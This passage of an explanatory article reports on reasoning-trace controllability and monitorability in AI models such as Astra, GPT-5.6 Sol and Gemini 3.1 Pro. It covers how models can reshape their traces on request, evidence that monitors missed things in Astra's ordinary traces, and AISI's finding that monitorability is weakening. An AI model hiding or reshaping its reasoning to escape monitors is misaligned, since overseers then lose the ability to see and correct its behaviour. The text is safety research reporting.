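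Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its trace 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's higher controllability, but that claim does not cover Astra's ability to do more without a trace. Architecture could still have contributed to that ability, and OpenAI reports that the two abilities rose together.

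Models other than Astra also have high controllability. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning trace than any other current model, and that nobody had noticed when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Gemini models generally scored higher than OpenAI's. A looped design is therefore probably not the only way to get this ability.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the traces. But in March 2026, OpenAI found that earlier models became less controllable with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning. Xiong and colleagues describe monitorability as a "free gift" of reinforcement learning, and Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make traces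 more informative. The effect evidently depends on what the training rewards and on the model it starts from, so it would be wrong to treat reinforcement learning as harmful in general.

It is also unclear how much controllability matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes whether controllability lowers monitorability as an open question. A model that can write its trace in lowercase on request may never hide anything unprompted. Astra's lower scores in ordinary conditions are more direct evidence of a problem, because they show what monitors missed when nobody had asked the model to change its trace.

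The trend may not be confined to OpenAI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

The remedy depends on the cause. A developer who has penalised length too heavily can weaken the penalty, and one who has accidentally penalised content can remove the error. Neither change would help much if a model writes less because it no longer needs to write out its reasoning. Such a model might need training like Anwar and colleagues' to keep its traces informative, even though the extra text wouldn't improve its answers. OpenAI is looking into this kind of training and into monitoring a model's internal activity instead. It has said it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.
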